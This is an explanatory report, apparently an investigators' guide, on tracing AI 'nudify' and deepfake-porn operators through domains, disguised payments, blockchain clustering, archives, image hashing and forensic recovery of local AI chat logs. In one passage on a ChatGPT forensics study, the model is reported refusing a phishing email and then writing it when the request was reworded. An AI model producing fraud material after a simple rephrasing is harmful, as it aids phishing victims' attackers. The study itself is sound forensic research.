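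Bellingcat then looked up the domains' hosting history. Some had used servers shared with thousands of unrelated sites, which doesn't indicate a connection. The dedicated server with 35 related domains was more useful, especially because most of them resolved to it on the same two dates in 2023. It also hosted a clone of an unrelated AI writing site, which Bellingcat later found being used as a redirect to disguise payments.

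Anyone can copy a layout or point a domain at somebody else's website. A redirect from Undress to ClothOff therefore reflects a choice by the owner of the Undress domain, and ClothOff may not have agreed to it. The dedicated server and its payment redirect are harder to explain unless the people behind the brands were cooperating. Bellingcat described a "loosely affiliated network" and did not claim that one company owned everything. Its diagram uses solid lines for verified connections and dashed lines for suspected ones.

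The company names are weaker evidence because the operator supplies them. In February 2025 the owner of BS Europe told Bellingcat that ClothOff had used his company's name without permission, and that it had never owned the sites or taken money from their users. ClothOff later listed a business in Buenos Aires. CBS News' *AI "nudify" sites lack transparency, researcher says* describes how reporters visited that address and found the office of a YouTube channel, where an employee had never heard of ClothOff. Bellingcat also concluded that the portrait of ClothOff's supposed chief executive was AI-generated.

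Linking the network to a person took more inference. A seller account that collected money for ClothOff on G2A, a marketplace for video games, listed a Delaware company on its profile. According to Bellingcat, that company's chief executive owned 96 of the 100 shares in a New Zealand company that a second G2A seller listed. The executive also claimed on LinkedIn to be a board member of a gaming site that, like DrawNudes, had once named GG Technology as its owner. The shareholding comes from an official register, but it does not show that the executive knew what the G2A accounts were selling or controlled ClothOff. Bellingcat wrote only that this person "may be behind" the network. The executive did not reply to its questions.

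The German magazine Der Spiegel later identified several people allegedly behind ClothOff, using a database that its operators had apparently left open to the internet. Operators have less reason to put false names in an internal database than to put a false company name on a public web page. Reporters still have to establish that the database is genuine and that a person named in it is a manager, not a contractor.

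Lawsuits have since tested some of these connections. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the alleged operators of a group of nudify sites. The defendants included Itai Tech and Sol Ecom, a Florida company whose name Bellingcat had found on DrawNudes. In October 2025 lawyers from a Yale Law School clinic sued ClothOff's alleged operator, a company registered in the British Virgin Islands, on behalf of a New Jersey teenager. The lawyers believed that the people behind the company were in Belarus. A claimant may have a company's name and address long before finding anyone who will take responsibility for it.

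### Disguised card payments

Many payment companies refuse this kind of business, so ClothOff and the related sites hid it from them. One Undress site sent customers paying by card through AIGenerations.net, which used the processor 2Checkout. A Nudify site sent customers through GeneratePhotoAI.com to Stripe. Bellingcat identified Stripe using an ordinary browser's developer tools, which list the outside addresses a page contacts. ClothOff's sales staff, whom it called dealers, told other customers to buy a particular video-game key from a seller on G2A, then credited them with "coins" for making images. CBS News reports that later redirect sites pretended to sell flowers and photography lessons. PayPal told CBS News that it had banned ClothOff and closed such accounts when it found them, but ClothOff often opened new ones.

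The payment company's records in these cases describe the flowers or the game key, so a legal demand that mentions only ClothOff may turn up nothing, even at a company that handled thousands of its sales. The investigator needs the redirect domain, the G2A seller's username or the merchant name on a customer's card statement, and also the date, because the sites often changed payment routes.

The cryptocurrency payment pages were less disguised, and those for ClothOff and DrawNudes both sent customers to one Coinbase account, named ClothOffAI. This shared account is some of Bellingcat's best evidence of a financial connection between the two brands. However, a payment agent could have opened it for two separate owners, in which case Coinbase would have the agent's details.

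Bellingcat's *AnyDream* (2023) traces a card payment to a named account holder. AnyDream was a Californian image generator that let customers upload a face. In September 2023 it told users it had lost access to Stripe, which bans adult services. It later sent customers to another site, Hire Afar, to pay. Hire Afar was supposedly a network for remote software workers, but it passed the customers to a Stripe account in the name of AnyDream's founder. Customers said the charge appeared on their cards as "AnyDream www.hireafar.ca".

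Other records led to the founder. AnyDream asked for PayPal payments to a Gmail address, and when Bellingcat entered that address on PayPal's site, the founder's name and photograph appeared. The founder had registered AnyDream as a business name in Alameda County, California. The AnyDream and Hire Afar websites both displayed a copyright notice for a company named Open Insights, and the UK's company register listed the founder as sole director of Open Insights VT Ltd. These records come from different sources, so a single mistake or forgery could not account for all of them.

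AnyDream replied that it had new owners, whom it would not identify, and that they had left the founder's name on the Stripe account by mistake. But the redirect was in use by 10 October 2023, and weeks later the administrator of AnyDream's Discord server was still giving customers the founder's personal email address. Bellingcat reasonably concluded that the founder had been involved when the redirect began. The evidence does not show who was running the business by late November. The Stripe account disappeared shortly after Bellingcat asked Stripe for comment, but financial companies generally have to keep customer and transaction records for years after an account closes.

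### Intermediaries, dealers and Telegram Stars

The institute's automated survey found references to Square on 39 of the 181 sites, Stripe on 25 and PayPal on 20. These counts cover names, logos and pieces of code, and the researchers did not verify that the sites could take payments through those companies. A site may display a familiar logo to look trustworthy. "Square" is an ordinary word that an image generator might use for the shape of a picture, so the count for Square may be too high.

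The researchers followed the payment steps by hand and found that some sites sent card payments through an intermediary that paid the site in cryptocurrency. Lakatos names one such intermediary, Luxury Fintech. Some of the sites in the Indicator sample used Coinbase, PayPal, Mercuryo and Telegram to accept card payments, either directly or through Luxury Fintech. The customer's bank may see only a purchase of cryptocurrency. The intermediary may have records of both the card that paid and the wallet that received the money, so an investigator has good reason to contact it early.

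One of the institute's 28 sites, with more than a million visitors a month, also used dealers who accepted money on their personal Venmo, Cash App, Zelle and Revolut accounts. The site recruited them through a public Google form, promising $1,000 to $5,000 a month. The name on such an account is often real, but the dealer may never have met the operator. The dealer's outgoing payments are more useful because they lead one step closer to the site.

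Company records can also fail to identify the operator. A busy site in the institute's sample had registrations in Belize and England, including one at a residential address in Norwich, and its terms of service were subject to Estonian law. One company took the customers' money and another provided the service. Even if a payment firm correctly names its client, that company may have no control over the image generator.

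At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, the in-app currency of the messaging service Telegram, and many nudify bots on Telegram accept nothing else. When customers buy Stars through Apple or Google, their card statements show an app-store purchase and don't mention the bot. Apple or Google can confirm the purchase, but Telegram would have to link the spent Stars to a particular bot and the bot to the account that created it. The bot's owner can convert Stars into the cryptocurrency Toncoin, whose transactions are recorded on a public ledger.

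### Grouping cryptocurrency addresses

A blockchain is a public ledger that records every transfer of a cryptocurrency between addresses, which are strings of letters and numbers with no names attached. Deleting a website does not affect this record. The institute found cryptocurrency references on 24 sites, and 20 of them displayed at least one address. It believes the true number is higher, because some payment processors create a new address for each sale.

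To work out which Bitcoin addresses belong to the same holder, analysts most often rely on the rule that addresses spent from in the same transaction probably do, because each address needs a signature from its own secret key. For example, if three customers pay 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 bitcoin to addresses A, B and C, and somebody later spends all 0.06 in one transaction, the same person or service probably controls all three addresses. The rule fails when unrelated people deliberately combine their payments in one transaction, as some privacy tools allow. It can also mislead when a software company holds keys for many customers.

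A second rule is that change usually goes back to the sender. If the transaction sends 0.05 bitcoin to a cryptocurrency exchange, pays a fee of 0.0001 and sends the other 0.0099 to a new address, D, then D probably also belongs to the sender. Analysts have to tell the payment from the change using clues such as round amounts and whether an address has appeared before. A mistake can put two strangers' addresses in the same group, and each further guess builds on that error.

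The third method uses information from outside the ledger. An investigator can make a small purchase from a service and see where the money goes, or obtain a list of addresses from a seized server. The spending and change rules do not work on Ethereum, where each transfer normally leaves from a single account. Analysts there look for patterns such as several accounts sending money to the same deposit address at an exchange.

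None of these methods gives the holder's name. The name usually comes from an exchange, which checks customers' identity documents before letting them turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money. Once the trail reaches an exchange's deposit address, police can ask the exchange for the customer's name, linked bank account and login records. These identify either the person who received the money or a person whose documents somebody else used to open the account.

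### The dispute over Chainalysis in the Sterlingov case

In *United States v. Sterlingov*, a court considered how reliable such grouping is. Prosecutors accused Roman Sterlingov of running Bitcoin Fog, a mixer. Mixers pool customers' coins and pay out different ones to break the trail on the ledger. The prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, a Chainalysis program that groups addresses with all three methods and attaches labels such as the name of an exchange or mixer.

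The defence argued that nobody had properly tested Reactor. A Chainalysis witness testified that she was unaware of scientific evidence for its accuracy. A defence expert from CipherTrace, a rival company, said that courts should not use Chainalysis's attributions. Chainalysis maintained that its methods were deliberately conservative and would miss addresses more often than they would include wrong ones. But the company had no measured error rate, so the court could not put a figure on either kind of mistake.

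Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence, and in March 2024 a jury in Washington convicted Sterlingov of money laundering conspiracy and other charges. His ruling means that the method met the legal standard for a jury to hear it, but the method's error rate has still not been established.

Prosecutors also had evidence that depended much less on the software. They traced the payment for Bitcoin Fog's domain through a series of accounts, including one in Sterlingov's name at the exchange Mt. Gox. The same approach can work for a nudify site, whose owner may have paid the first registration fee less carefully than later bills.

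An analyst who reports a group of addresses can say which rule produced each link. A reader can then see whether the conclusion holds without the change-address guesses, and the other side can check the transactions on the public ledger. A commercial label such as "ClothOff wallet" is much harder to check if the company keeps its sources secret.

### Seizing CFake's domains

The authorities can also take control of a domain, as they did in June 2026 with CFake.com and SocFake.com. CFake hosted finished sexual forgeries of famous women, uploaded by its users, and was not a nudify service. It dated from 2007, long before today's image generators. The OECD's *Administrator of Global Deepfake Porn Site Faces Trial in Paris* (2026) describes the site's contents as AI-generated, but CFake's own notice referred to retouched and altered photographs, so some may be older kinds of forgery.

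The case began when Italian police alerted their US counterparts. The US Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women* describes how American investigators then developed evidence and shared it with France under the Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime. The Council of Europe's *Domain names publishing nude digital forgeries of famous women seized* lists the treaty powers that helped, including the urgent preservation of data, orders to produce it and the seizure of digital evidence.

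The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) reports that on 5 May 2026 US authorities passed on information about CFake, along with a server they had seized in the United States. French gendarmes identified the suspected administrator, a 47-year-old IT worker, and arrested him in Nice on 10 June. They seized his computer equipment and 34.7 ether, worth €48,521, which prosecutors describe as advertising income. He was due to stand trial on 7 July, accused of running a platform for illegal transactions and of complicity in spreading deepfakes. Prosecutors have not said which record the gendarmes used to identify him.

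The American request for the domains did not depend on identifying a suspect. A Homeland Security agent's affidavit, attached to the US District Court's *Warrant by Telephone or Other Reliable Electronic Means* (2026), relies mostly on what any visitor to the site could see, the public WHOIS records and an interview with one victim. The WHOIS records listed a privacy service as the owner, but the judge had to decide only whether there was probable cause to believe that someone had used the domains to commit a crime. The victim's interview and the site's own pages were enough to establish that.

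The warrant went to Verisign, the .com registry in Virginia, so the operator's registrar did not have to cooperate. Verisign had to point both names to servers that the government chose and block any transfer or change. Visitors would then see a seizure notice, and nobody could let the names lapse and re-register them. The Justice Department calls this the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, the May 2025 US law against publishing intimate forgeries without consent. If a foreign registry managed the domain ending, US investigators would generally need help from abroad.

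The domain seizure did not include the site's files, but the Americans had already obtained a server by 5 May. The site was still working when the agent swore the affidavit on 5 June, so investigators may have copied the server without shutting the site down, or the operator may have moved to another machine. Either way, investigators had evidence from a server at least a month before the seizure notice could warn the operator.

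The French prosecutors report 300,000 images, 7,000 videos, 200,000 user accounts and about 50 uploads a day. Figures like these could come from the server's database.

### The Manhattan seizure and replacement domains

On 14 September 2026, the Manhattan D.A.'s Office announced the seizure of 12 domains. It said the sites had published and sold sexual deepfakes of about 1,200 people, mostly public figures. Prosecutors allege that the people under investigation used AI tools to make the videos from existing photographs and footage. The announcement does not mention any seized servers. Greig (2026) reports in *Manhattan DA takes down 12 AI deepfake porn sites* that the office did not release the sites' names and that the district attorney, Alvin Bragg, declined to say whether arrests or charges would follow. Without the names, outsiders cannot search DNS history or certificate logs for related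 sites, and victims may be unable to tell whether a site that showed their image was seized.

Prosecutors in Manhattan say they will keep watching for the same sites under new domains. The US Department of Justice's *Justice Department Seizes Domains Behind Major Information Stealing Malware Operation* shows why. In May 2025 the US government seized two domains through which criminals used LummaC2, a program that steals passwords and other data. The next day its administrators told customers about three replacements, and the government seized those a day later. The new domains gave investigators more to trace, since each one needed its own registration and server, and the announcement to customers connected them to the old ones.

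## Finding surviving copies of deleted pages, outputs and models

Copies of a deleted service's pages and pictures may survive in places its operator never controlled. In early 2024, Bellingcat could read old versions of ClothOff's pages in Google's cache, the search engine's store of pages it had indexed. Search Engine Land's *Google Search completely kills the cache feature* reports that Google removed the cache links from its results in January 2024 and disabled the search command for opening cached pages nine months later. Google now links to the Wayback Machine instead. SiliconANGLE's *Google Search now links to ancient websites* (2024) dates this change to 11 September.

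### Web archives

The Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, keeps captures of web pages indefinitely. The address of each capture contains the date and time, so an investigator can find roughly when a nudify site changed its prices or company name by comparing captures. The archive's crawler does not log in, so it may have saved a site's front page and terms of service but not the customers' galleries. A capture can also combine a page saved on one day with pictures saved on another, so the investigator has to check the date of each part.

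A missing capture in the Wayback Machine is weak evidence that a page never existed. A site's owner can ask the archive to exclude the site, which hides even the old captures from the public. Archiveteam volunteers were still revising their *List of websites excluded from the Wayback Machine* in August 2026. Other owners block the archive because they fear that AI companies will take their material from it. Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026) covers local newspapers, and its *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026) names Reddit, where an operator might have advertised. An investigator who finds a useful capture has good reason to save it the same day, since it could later be hidden.

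Archive.today, a separate service that saves pages when a user asks, is less trustworthy. Wikipedia's editors stopped accepting its links in February 2026, according to The Signpost (2026), Wikipedia's own newspaper. They had found evidence that its operator altered archived pages to discredit a blogger, according to heise online's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. The operator is also anonymous, so a court would have nobody to question about how the service works. A page that survives only there is a lead that the investigator needs to confirm with another source.

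### Caches, platforms and phones

A content-delivery network can keep copies of a site's pictures for a few hours after the site's server goes offline, and an investigator who knows a picture's exact address may still be able to download it.

Copies that other people made can outlast the original. Somebody may have reposted a picture on a social network or forwarded it to another group. A forwarded Telegram post usually shows the name of the channel it came from, which can help identify a channel that no longer exists. Customers, victims and their friends may also have the picture on their phones, even if the sender has withdrawn the message, because many phones save received pictures to the photo library.

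| Place | How long a copy usually lasts | What can end it sooner |
|---|---|---|
| Wayback Machine | Indefinitely | The site owner's exclusion request |
| Google's cached pages | No public access since September 2024 | |
| Content-delivery cache | Hours to weeks; two hours at Cloudflare if the site sets no period | The owner clears the cache |
| Repost on a social platform | Until the uploader or platform removes it | A complaint or an account ban |
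| Group chat or channel | Until the sender or an administrator deletes it | Automatic deletion timers |
| Recipient's iPhone | Until the owner deletes it, then about 30 days in the "Recently Deleted" album | The owner empties the album |
| Phone backup in the cloud | Until a newer backup replaces it; Apple keeps the last one for 180 days after the user turns backups off | The user deletes the backup |
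| Mirror of a model | Until the uploader or the site removes it | A complaint to the site |

Recipients can hand over their own copies without a warrant, so it is worth asking them early, before they delete a picture out of embarrassment or replace their phones.

### Mirrored models

Open-weight models also disappear from the public sites where people usually download them, such as Hugging Face. In August 2024 the company Runway removed its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face, but mirrors that other users had already made stayed on the site. An examiner can often download a mirror to test whether a deleted model could have made a disputed picture.

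The person who uploaded the mirror may have changed it. Hugging Face displays a hash for each large file, which the examiner can compare with an older record, such as the list that Ollama keeps on a seized disk. A mismatch does not prove tampering, because people often convert models to smaller or safer file formats, which changes the hash but may barely affect how the model behaves.

Small fine-tunes are harder to find. One that imitates a particular private person may have had only a dozen downloads, and the last copy may be on a customer's computer. The model-sharing site may still have the uploader's account details, and police can ask the site to preserve them. A mirror shows that a model existed and what it can do, but not which downloaders used it.

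### Capturing a page or file

A copy is more useful when somebody else can check where it came from. For each item, the investigator should keep:

1. The full address, including anything after a question mark, and the account used if the page required a login.
2. The date and time, with the time zone.
3. The headers, which are the lines a server sends before the page itself. They include the server's own clock time and sometimes the date when somebody last changed the file.
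4. The original file and the page's code, with a screenshot as a supplement.
5. A hash of each file, computed immediately.
6. A log of everyone who has handled the files, with dates and reasons.

Some capture tools store the request, headers and response together in WARC, the file format that web archives use. A hash of the file can reveal changes made after the investigator computed it, but not earlier tampering. Saving the same page to the Wayback Machine gives the investigator a copy made by an organisation with no stake in the case.

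If a parent receives the forged photograph of the headteacher in a group chat and saves the file, an examiner gets the picture as the app delivered it, with any data the app left inside. A screenshot would instead be a new file with its own date and the dimensions of the phone's screen, and it would include the edges of the chat window. Its hash will not match any copy of the original.

More tolerant methods also do poorly on screenshots. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested 21 ways of recognising altered copies of a picture. When they placed pictures inside a screenshot template, the best method found 18 per cent of the originals and the perceptual hashes, described below, found none. They also note that a screenshot strips or invalidates a file's Content Credentials. But the parent's screenshot records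 the sender's name, the time of the message and the surrounding conversation, which the saved file lacks, so the parent should keep both and leave the message on the phone.

### Child abuse imagery

None of this applies to sexual images of children. Private people, including victims' relatives, journalists and researchers, must not save, photograph, forward or archive them, even as evidence. US federal law makes possession a crime, and its definition includes realistic computer-generated pictures and altered pictures of an identifiable child. The law allows a narrow defence for someone who had fewer than three such images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to law enforcement, without letting anyone else see them. In the UK, downloading an image can count as making it, and the law also covers realistic fakes.

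Someone who comes across child sexual abuse material should write down the web address, the time and any username, close the page and report it. In the United States, reports go to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, and in the UK to the Internet Watch Foundation. INHOPE, an international association of hotlines, lists those in other countries. Anyone who has received such a picture on their phone should call the police and ask what to do with the device. Children can use the US centre's Take It Down service to have platforms look for a picture of them without uploading it.

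### Exact and perceptual hashes

To find reposts that a platform has resized or compressed, investigators use perceptual hashes, codes that stay similar when a picture changes slightly. PDQ, which Facebook released in 2019, shrinks a picture to a small grid of brightness values. It then uses the discrete cosine transform to turn the grid into 256 numbers, each measuring how strongly the brightness follows one coarse pattern, such as a single broad wave from left to right. PDQ writes a 1 for each number above the median and a 0 for the others. Compression and resizing mostly affect fine detail, so they change few of the 256 bits.

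A program compares two pictures by counting the bits that differ between their PDQ hashes, a figure known as the Hamming distance. The hashes of two unrelated pictures differ in about 128 of their 256 bits, the number expected by chance. PDQ's developers recommend treating a distance of 30 or less as a confident match.

McKeown and Buchanan (2022), in *Hamming Distributions of Popular Perceptual Hashing Techniques*, altered 250,000 Flickr photographs and compared each with its original. They give the distances as proportions, which the table converts into bits.

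| Change to the picture | Average PDQ bits changed, out of 256 |
|---|---|
| Heavy JPEG compression | 2 |
| Enlargement by half | 6 |
| Windows thumbnail | 18 |
| Small logo in a corner | 26 |
| 5 per cent cut from every edge | 83 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 101 |
| Mirror image | 127 |

By this measure, PDQ cannot distinguish a mirrored copy from an unrelated picture. Cropping a screenshot to the edges of the picture may restore a match, but the table suggests the crop has to be accurate.

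Dalins, Wilson and Boudry (2019) got similar results in *PDQ & TMK + PDQF*, using 225,887 images from ten Australian police investigations. PDQ matched 99.96 per cent of copies converted to another file format. It missed just over half of those with a large, opaque logo, and removing less than 5 per cent of a picture was enough to prevent a match. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, PDQ found 49.5 per cent of altered copies overall, and none after a crop that kept 70 per cent of each side. The overall figure depends heavily on how many severe changes the researchers included, so it does not predict how many reposts a real search will find.

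Learned methods, which use neural networks trained on many pictures, are better at matching cropped pictures. The best one in the benchmark found 75.5 per cent of the altered copies. Somebody with access to the network could defeat any of these methods with changes too small to see. A search can therefore find nothing even when reposts exist.

Perceptual hashes also produce false matches. *MONET* (2026), a paper on assembling a large image collection, shows groups of unrelated pictures whose hashes differed by a single bit under pHash, an older 64-bit method. One group contained a bee, a bird, a motocross rider and a coffee mug, each small against a plain background. McKeown and Buchanan found that adding the same border to unrelated photographs made their hashes more alike, so pictures from a service that puts the same border on all its output may match too easily.

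Longer hash lists also produce more false matches. If two unrelated pictures match with probability p, a picture that is not on a list of N hashes produces N × p false matches on average. With a million hashes and a p of one in ten million, that is 0.1 per picture, or about 100 for an investigator who checks 1,000 unlisted pictures. Somebody has to look at each match before acting on it.

A PDQ match for a face swap may be the innocent photograph that the operator started from, rather than a copy of the fake. Kazempourradi and colleagues edited parts of 6,000 pictures, and PDQ still ranked the unedited original first for about 75 per cent of them. Such a match helps a victim show which picture somebody misused, but the investigator has to compare it with the fake by eye before calling it a repost.

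Audio fingerprints, which are short codes computed from the sound, can help find copies of a recording. In the same benchmark, the open-source fingerprinting method Chromaprint recognised every ten-second excerpt of speech, but only 1 per cent of recordings whose pitch had been raised slightly.

### Finding reposts with hash lists

Adults can use StopNCII.org, run by the UK charity SWGfL, to hash an intimate picture on their own device without uploading it. The service shares the hash with participating platforms, which look for matching uploads. Hash lists still need protection, because researchers have reconstructed recognisable pictures from hashes made with the PDQ algorithm.

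According to Ofcom (2026), the communications regulator, UK platforms had to have hash matching in place by 30 September 2026 or prove that they used something equally effective. Platforms that don't comply risk fines of up to 10 per cent of worldwide revenue. Ofcom's *draft guidance on appropriate proportion of human review* advises platforms to check more matches by hand if they have set the system to catch as many copies as possible or if nobody has verified the hashes.

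The upload record for a matching picture can be more useful to an investigator than the match itself. It may include an account, a time and a network address, which police can ask the platform to preserve. The account may belong to the operator or to a stranger who found the picture elsewhere, so the earliest upload is usually the best place to start. The earliest known upload may not be the first, because smaller sites and private chats may not check uploads for matches.

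### Wayback captures in US courts

Under Rule 901 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, a party must offer enough evidence for a jury to find that an exhibit is what the party claims. In *US v Gasperini* (2018), the Second Circuit upheld the use of Wayback Machine captures in a criminal case about fraudulent ad clicks. The Internet Archive's office manager had explained how the archive works, compared the screenshots with its records and testified that they matched. The court distinguished *Novak v Tucows*, a civil case in which a judge had excluded captures because no witness explained where they came from. In *Marten Transport v Plattform Advertising* (2016), a federal judge in Kansas also accepted an archive witness's testimony as sufficient.

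Some judges have accepted captures without a witness by taking judicial notice, which means treating a fact as beyond reasonable dispute. Judge Higginbotham (2022), in *Weinhoffer v. Davie Shoring*, rejected this for the Fifth Circuit because a private archive is not a source "whose accuracy cannot reasonably be questioned". The trial judge had relied on a capture and a printout of an online auction's terms. The appeal court also rejected the printout, because the office manager who had found the page on another company's website knew little about that site, and it reversed the judgment.

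The Internet Archive supplies signed affidavits for court use. LexisNexis (2019) gave the price as $250 per request, plus $20 or $30 per address and $100 for notarisation. The other side may also agree that a capture is accurate, and the State Bar of Michigan suggests questioning under oath the person who maintained the website. For copies that investigators made themselves, Rule 902(14) lets a qualified person certify in writing that a copy's hash matches the original's.

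An affidavit confirms that a capture matches the archive's records. The capture helps show what a site published and when, but seldom who created that content. Prosecutors in the Gasperini case could connect the captured pages to the defendant because the sites were registered to him.

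## Recovering prompts, models and outputs from seized devices

Web archives and reposts preserve what an operator published, but they seldom include the prompts and can't include pictures the operator never posted. If the operator used an open-weight model, the prompts and unposted pictures may exist only on the operator's computer or phone. CameraForensics' *The dark reality of Stable Diffusion* (2024), a blog post from a company that supplies investigators, notes that people can download this image generator for free and use it offline, with no built-in restrictions or moderation. When an operator does this, investigators have no AI provider to send a preservation request to.

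A seized device also helps when the operator used a commercial model. Many chat programs reach these models through an API that usually does not carry the conversation over from one request to the next. The program therefore keeps the whole exchange on the user's computer and sends it again with each new message, as Jeong, Lee and Park explain in *LangurTrace* (2025). The computer may still contain conversations that the provider erased months ago.

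### The order of examination

Examiners start with whatever will disappear first. If the computer is on, they copy its working memory, then the disk, and then look for backups and online accounts. They disconnect the device from the internet because the owner or an accomplice might erase it remotely.

Working memory can contain prompts that no program wrote to disk, text that the model generated, and sometimes the key to an encrypted disk. Murtuza used two free programs, LiME on Linux and WinPmem on Windows, to copy it during live chat sessions. Such a program takes up some memory and so changes the computer slightly. The examiner should note the program's name and the time, and hash the resulting file.

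*Forensic Analysis of Artifacts from Microsoft's Multi-Agent LLM Platform AutoGen* (Walker, Gharaibeh and colleagues, 2024) shows that linking an output to a computer can depend on capturing the computer's working memory. AutoGen lets several AI agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks, work together by exchanging messages. The disk and network traffic contained ample evidence that somebody had used AutoGen, but there was little outside working memory that could attribute an output to the computer.

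A computer that is off may still have a copy of its memory on disk. Windows writes one to a file named hiberfil.sys when a laptop hibernates. According to Magnet Forensics, which sells forensic software, this file can contain a near-complete copy but is tricky to collect and interpret. Windows also moves parts of memory to a page file on the disk when memory runs short.

Examiners next make a disk image, a copy of every part of the disk, including areas that no file occupies. They hash the image and work on a copy. If the owner encrypted the disk, the image may be unreadable without the password or recovery key, which is a good reason not to switch off an unlocked computer too soon. Murtuza assumed that the suspect had not used full disk encryption, file shredding or an operating system started from a removable drive, so the results apply to suspects who take few precautions.

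Backups may contain chats the operator later deleted. Windows sometimes keeps older versions of files in shadow copies. Phones back up to a computer or the cloud, and folders may synchronise with an online account. Police with a warrant for a laptop may need further legal authority to sign in to the owner's accounts.

Investigators can also use the device to identify which company to approach. Jeong and colleagues found API keys in several chat programs, including one that wrote them to its log in plain text. A provider can trace these keys to an account.

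### Prompt histories and model files

Murtuza tested Ollama, LM Studio and llama.cpp on six virtual machines, simulated computers that can be reset and copied exactly. Each program ran on Windows 11 and on Ubuntu, a version of Linux. Murtuza copied the disk before and after installing the program to see which files it had added. A fixed script then sent ten prompts, some containing invented keywords that are easy to search for, such as FORENSIC_KEYWORD_12345.

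After a normal shutdown, Murtuza recovered all ten prompts and replies from LM Studio on both systems, with their times and the name of the model. Ollama's history file contained all the prompts typed at its command line, but nothing that other programs sent through its API. With llama.cpp, the operating system's command history preserved a prompt only if it was part of the command that started the program. These results can help an examiner decide where to look, but a test of ten prompts on a clean machine can't establish how often a search will succeed on a laptop that somebody has used for years.

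Murtuza gives Ollama's history file the highest score for forensic value, but Jeong and colleagues think it has little value because most people use Ollama through a separate chat program. An examiner who finds Ollama with an almost empty history should therefore look for such a program. Jeong and colleagues tested one, Chatbox, which stores conversations in a single file with the time of each message and the model that wrote each reply.

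Murtuza found that, besides chats, LM Studio keeps a separate record of requests sent by scripts, which never appear in the chat window, and copies of files the user attached. The program also stores text it extracts from documents, so part of a stolen report may remain after the user deletes the report. Saved settings can show the standing instructions the user gave a model, which may help establish intent.

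Ollama keeps a list of each model's parts, called a manifest. The manifest stays on the disk until the user removes the model with Ollama's own command, which also deletes any parts that no other installed model shares. Ollama's server log may still identify the deleted model. Jeong and colleagues deleted five models and recovered the download records of all five from the log, including the hashes. LM Studio's download records include the web address, so an examiner may be able to download the same file again.

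Most models for programs such as Ollama use a format named GGUF, and each file begins with those four letters. Searching the whole disk image for them can find a model file that the user has moved or renamed. The start of the file also describes the model's type, size and degree of compression, which helps an examiner judge whether the model could have produced a disputed text. Ollama's settings may point to an external drive that the police have not yet seized.

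File locations can help show who used a model. On Windows, LM Studio saves its files in a user's folder, which links them to that user's login account. On Linux, Ollama's installer creates a separate system account and makes the models available to all users, so a model's location may not reveal who downloaded it.

Ollama's log also records the network address each request came from. This is usually 127.0.0.1, which means the request came from the same computer. Any other address suggests that somebody used the model from another machine.

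Murtuza suggests that choosing llama.cpp over LM Studio may indicate technical skill and awareness of forensics. This is weak evidence, since llama.cpp is a popular tool and LM Studio runs on it.

### Chats deleted through the program

Jeong and colleagues measured what remained after a user deleted items through a program's own menus. On a Windows 11 computer, they created 100 chats in each chat program and, where the program allowed it, uploaded 100 files and downloaded ten models. They deleted half of each. The table shows how many of the deleted items their tool, LangurTrace, recovered.

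| Program | Deleted chats | Deleted uploads | Records of deleted models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jan | 50 of 50 | Not supported | 5 of 5 |
| Chatbox | 29 of 50 | 50 of 50 | Does not download models |
| Msty | 0 of 50 | 50 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| LM Studio | 0 of 50 | 0 of 50 | 5 of 5 |
| GPT4All | 0 of 50 | Not reported | 0 of 5 |
| Ollama | Not tested | Not tested | 5 of 5 |

Recovery worked best with Jan because its detailed log also contained the conversations. Chatbox periodically backs up its main file, so a chat could survive deletion if the program had already backed it up. Chatbox also kept all 50 of the deleted pictures that a commercial model had generated. An examiner may be able to show which model the operator downloaded but not what the operator asked it.

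LM Studio was the easiest program to read in Murtuza's test, but Jeong and colleagues recovered no deleted chats from it. Murtuza calls its deleted chat files highly recoverable from unused disk space. The two studies may not conflict, because Jeong and colleagues did not search unused space, shadow copies or working memory. But Murtuza's expectation may be too optimistic, because a virtual machine's disk may keep deleted data longer than the solid-state drive in a real laptop.

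*Digital Forensic Investigation of the ChatGPT Windows Application* examines a program that sends prompts to a commercial provider. The researchers simulated criminal use on one Windows 11 computer. ChatGPT refused to write a phishing email for an invented bank, but wrote one when they asked for a regular email with the same details. They copied the computer's memory before and after deleting the application, without restarting in between, and both copies contained text from the bank email. Each copy was 16 gigabytes, but the paper lists 64 gigabytes of memory for the computer, so the copies may have been incomplete.

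The registry, a database of Windows settings, still had entries for the application after the researchers had deleted it and turned the computer off. These entries help show that somebody installed ChatGPT, but they don't contain the conversations. The researchers also used ChatGPT's export function, which produced files containing the account's conversations, user details and further timestamps. An examiner needs access to the account to run an export, but the operator may have left an earlier one in a downloads folder.

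### Why solid-state drives lose deleted files

Solid-state drives usually clear deleted files sooner than hard disks because they store data in flash memory, which has to erase a whole block of cells before it can write there again. To save time later, the operating system uses the TRIM command to tell the drive which areas no longer belong to a file, and the drive erases them in the background. Many drives return only zeros for those areas as soon as they receive the command, even if they have not yet erased them.

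The drive's own controller does the erasing, so it can continue whenever the drive has power, even after the police have seized the computer. A write blocker does not prevent this because it only blocks writes from outside the drive. Two images of the same drive may therefore have different hashes even though nobody tampered with it, and the examiner should be ready to explain why.

Walker and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, advise examiners of solid-state drives to concentrate on files that still exist. Deleted material is also most likely to survive there. Deleted messages can remain in a database's unused pages because the database file usually keeps the same space on the disk, so the operating system does not send a TRIM command for it. Jan's log and Chatbox's backups also survived because the user had deleted the chats but not those files.

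Exceptions include external drives whose USB adapters do not pass on TRIM commands and drives whose owners have switched TRIM off. Deleted data is usually harder to recover from phones because they encrypt their storage. An iPhone uses a separate key for each file, and the key disappears when the user deletes the file.

### Recovering a deleted chat from a phone's memory

If a phone is still on, its working memory may contain a deleted conversation. *Recovering and Rehosting Mobile Local LLM Conversations and Contexts via Memory Forensics*, by Xu, Oygenblik and colleagues, describes ORISA, a system that recovers such conversations from Android apps that run a language model on the phone itself.

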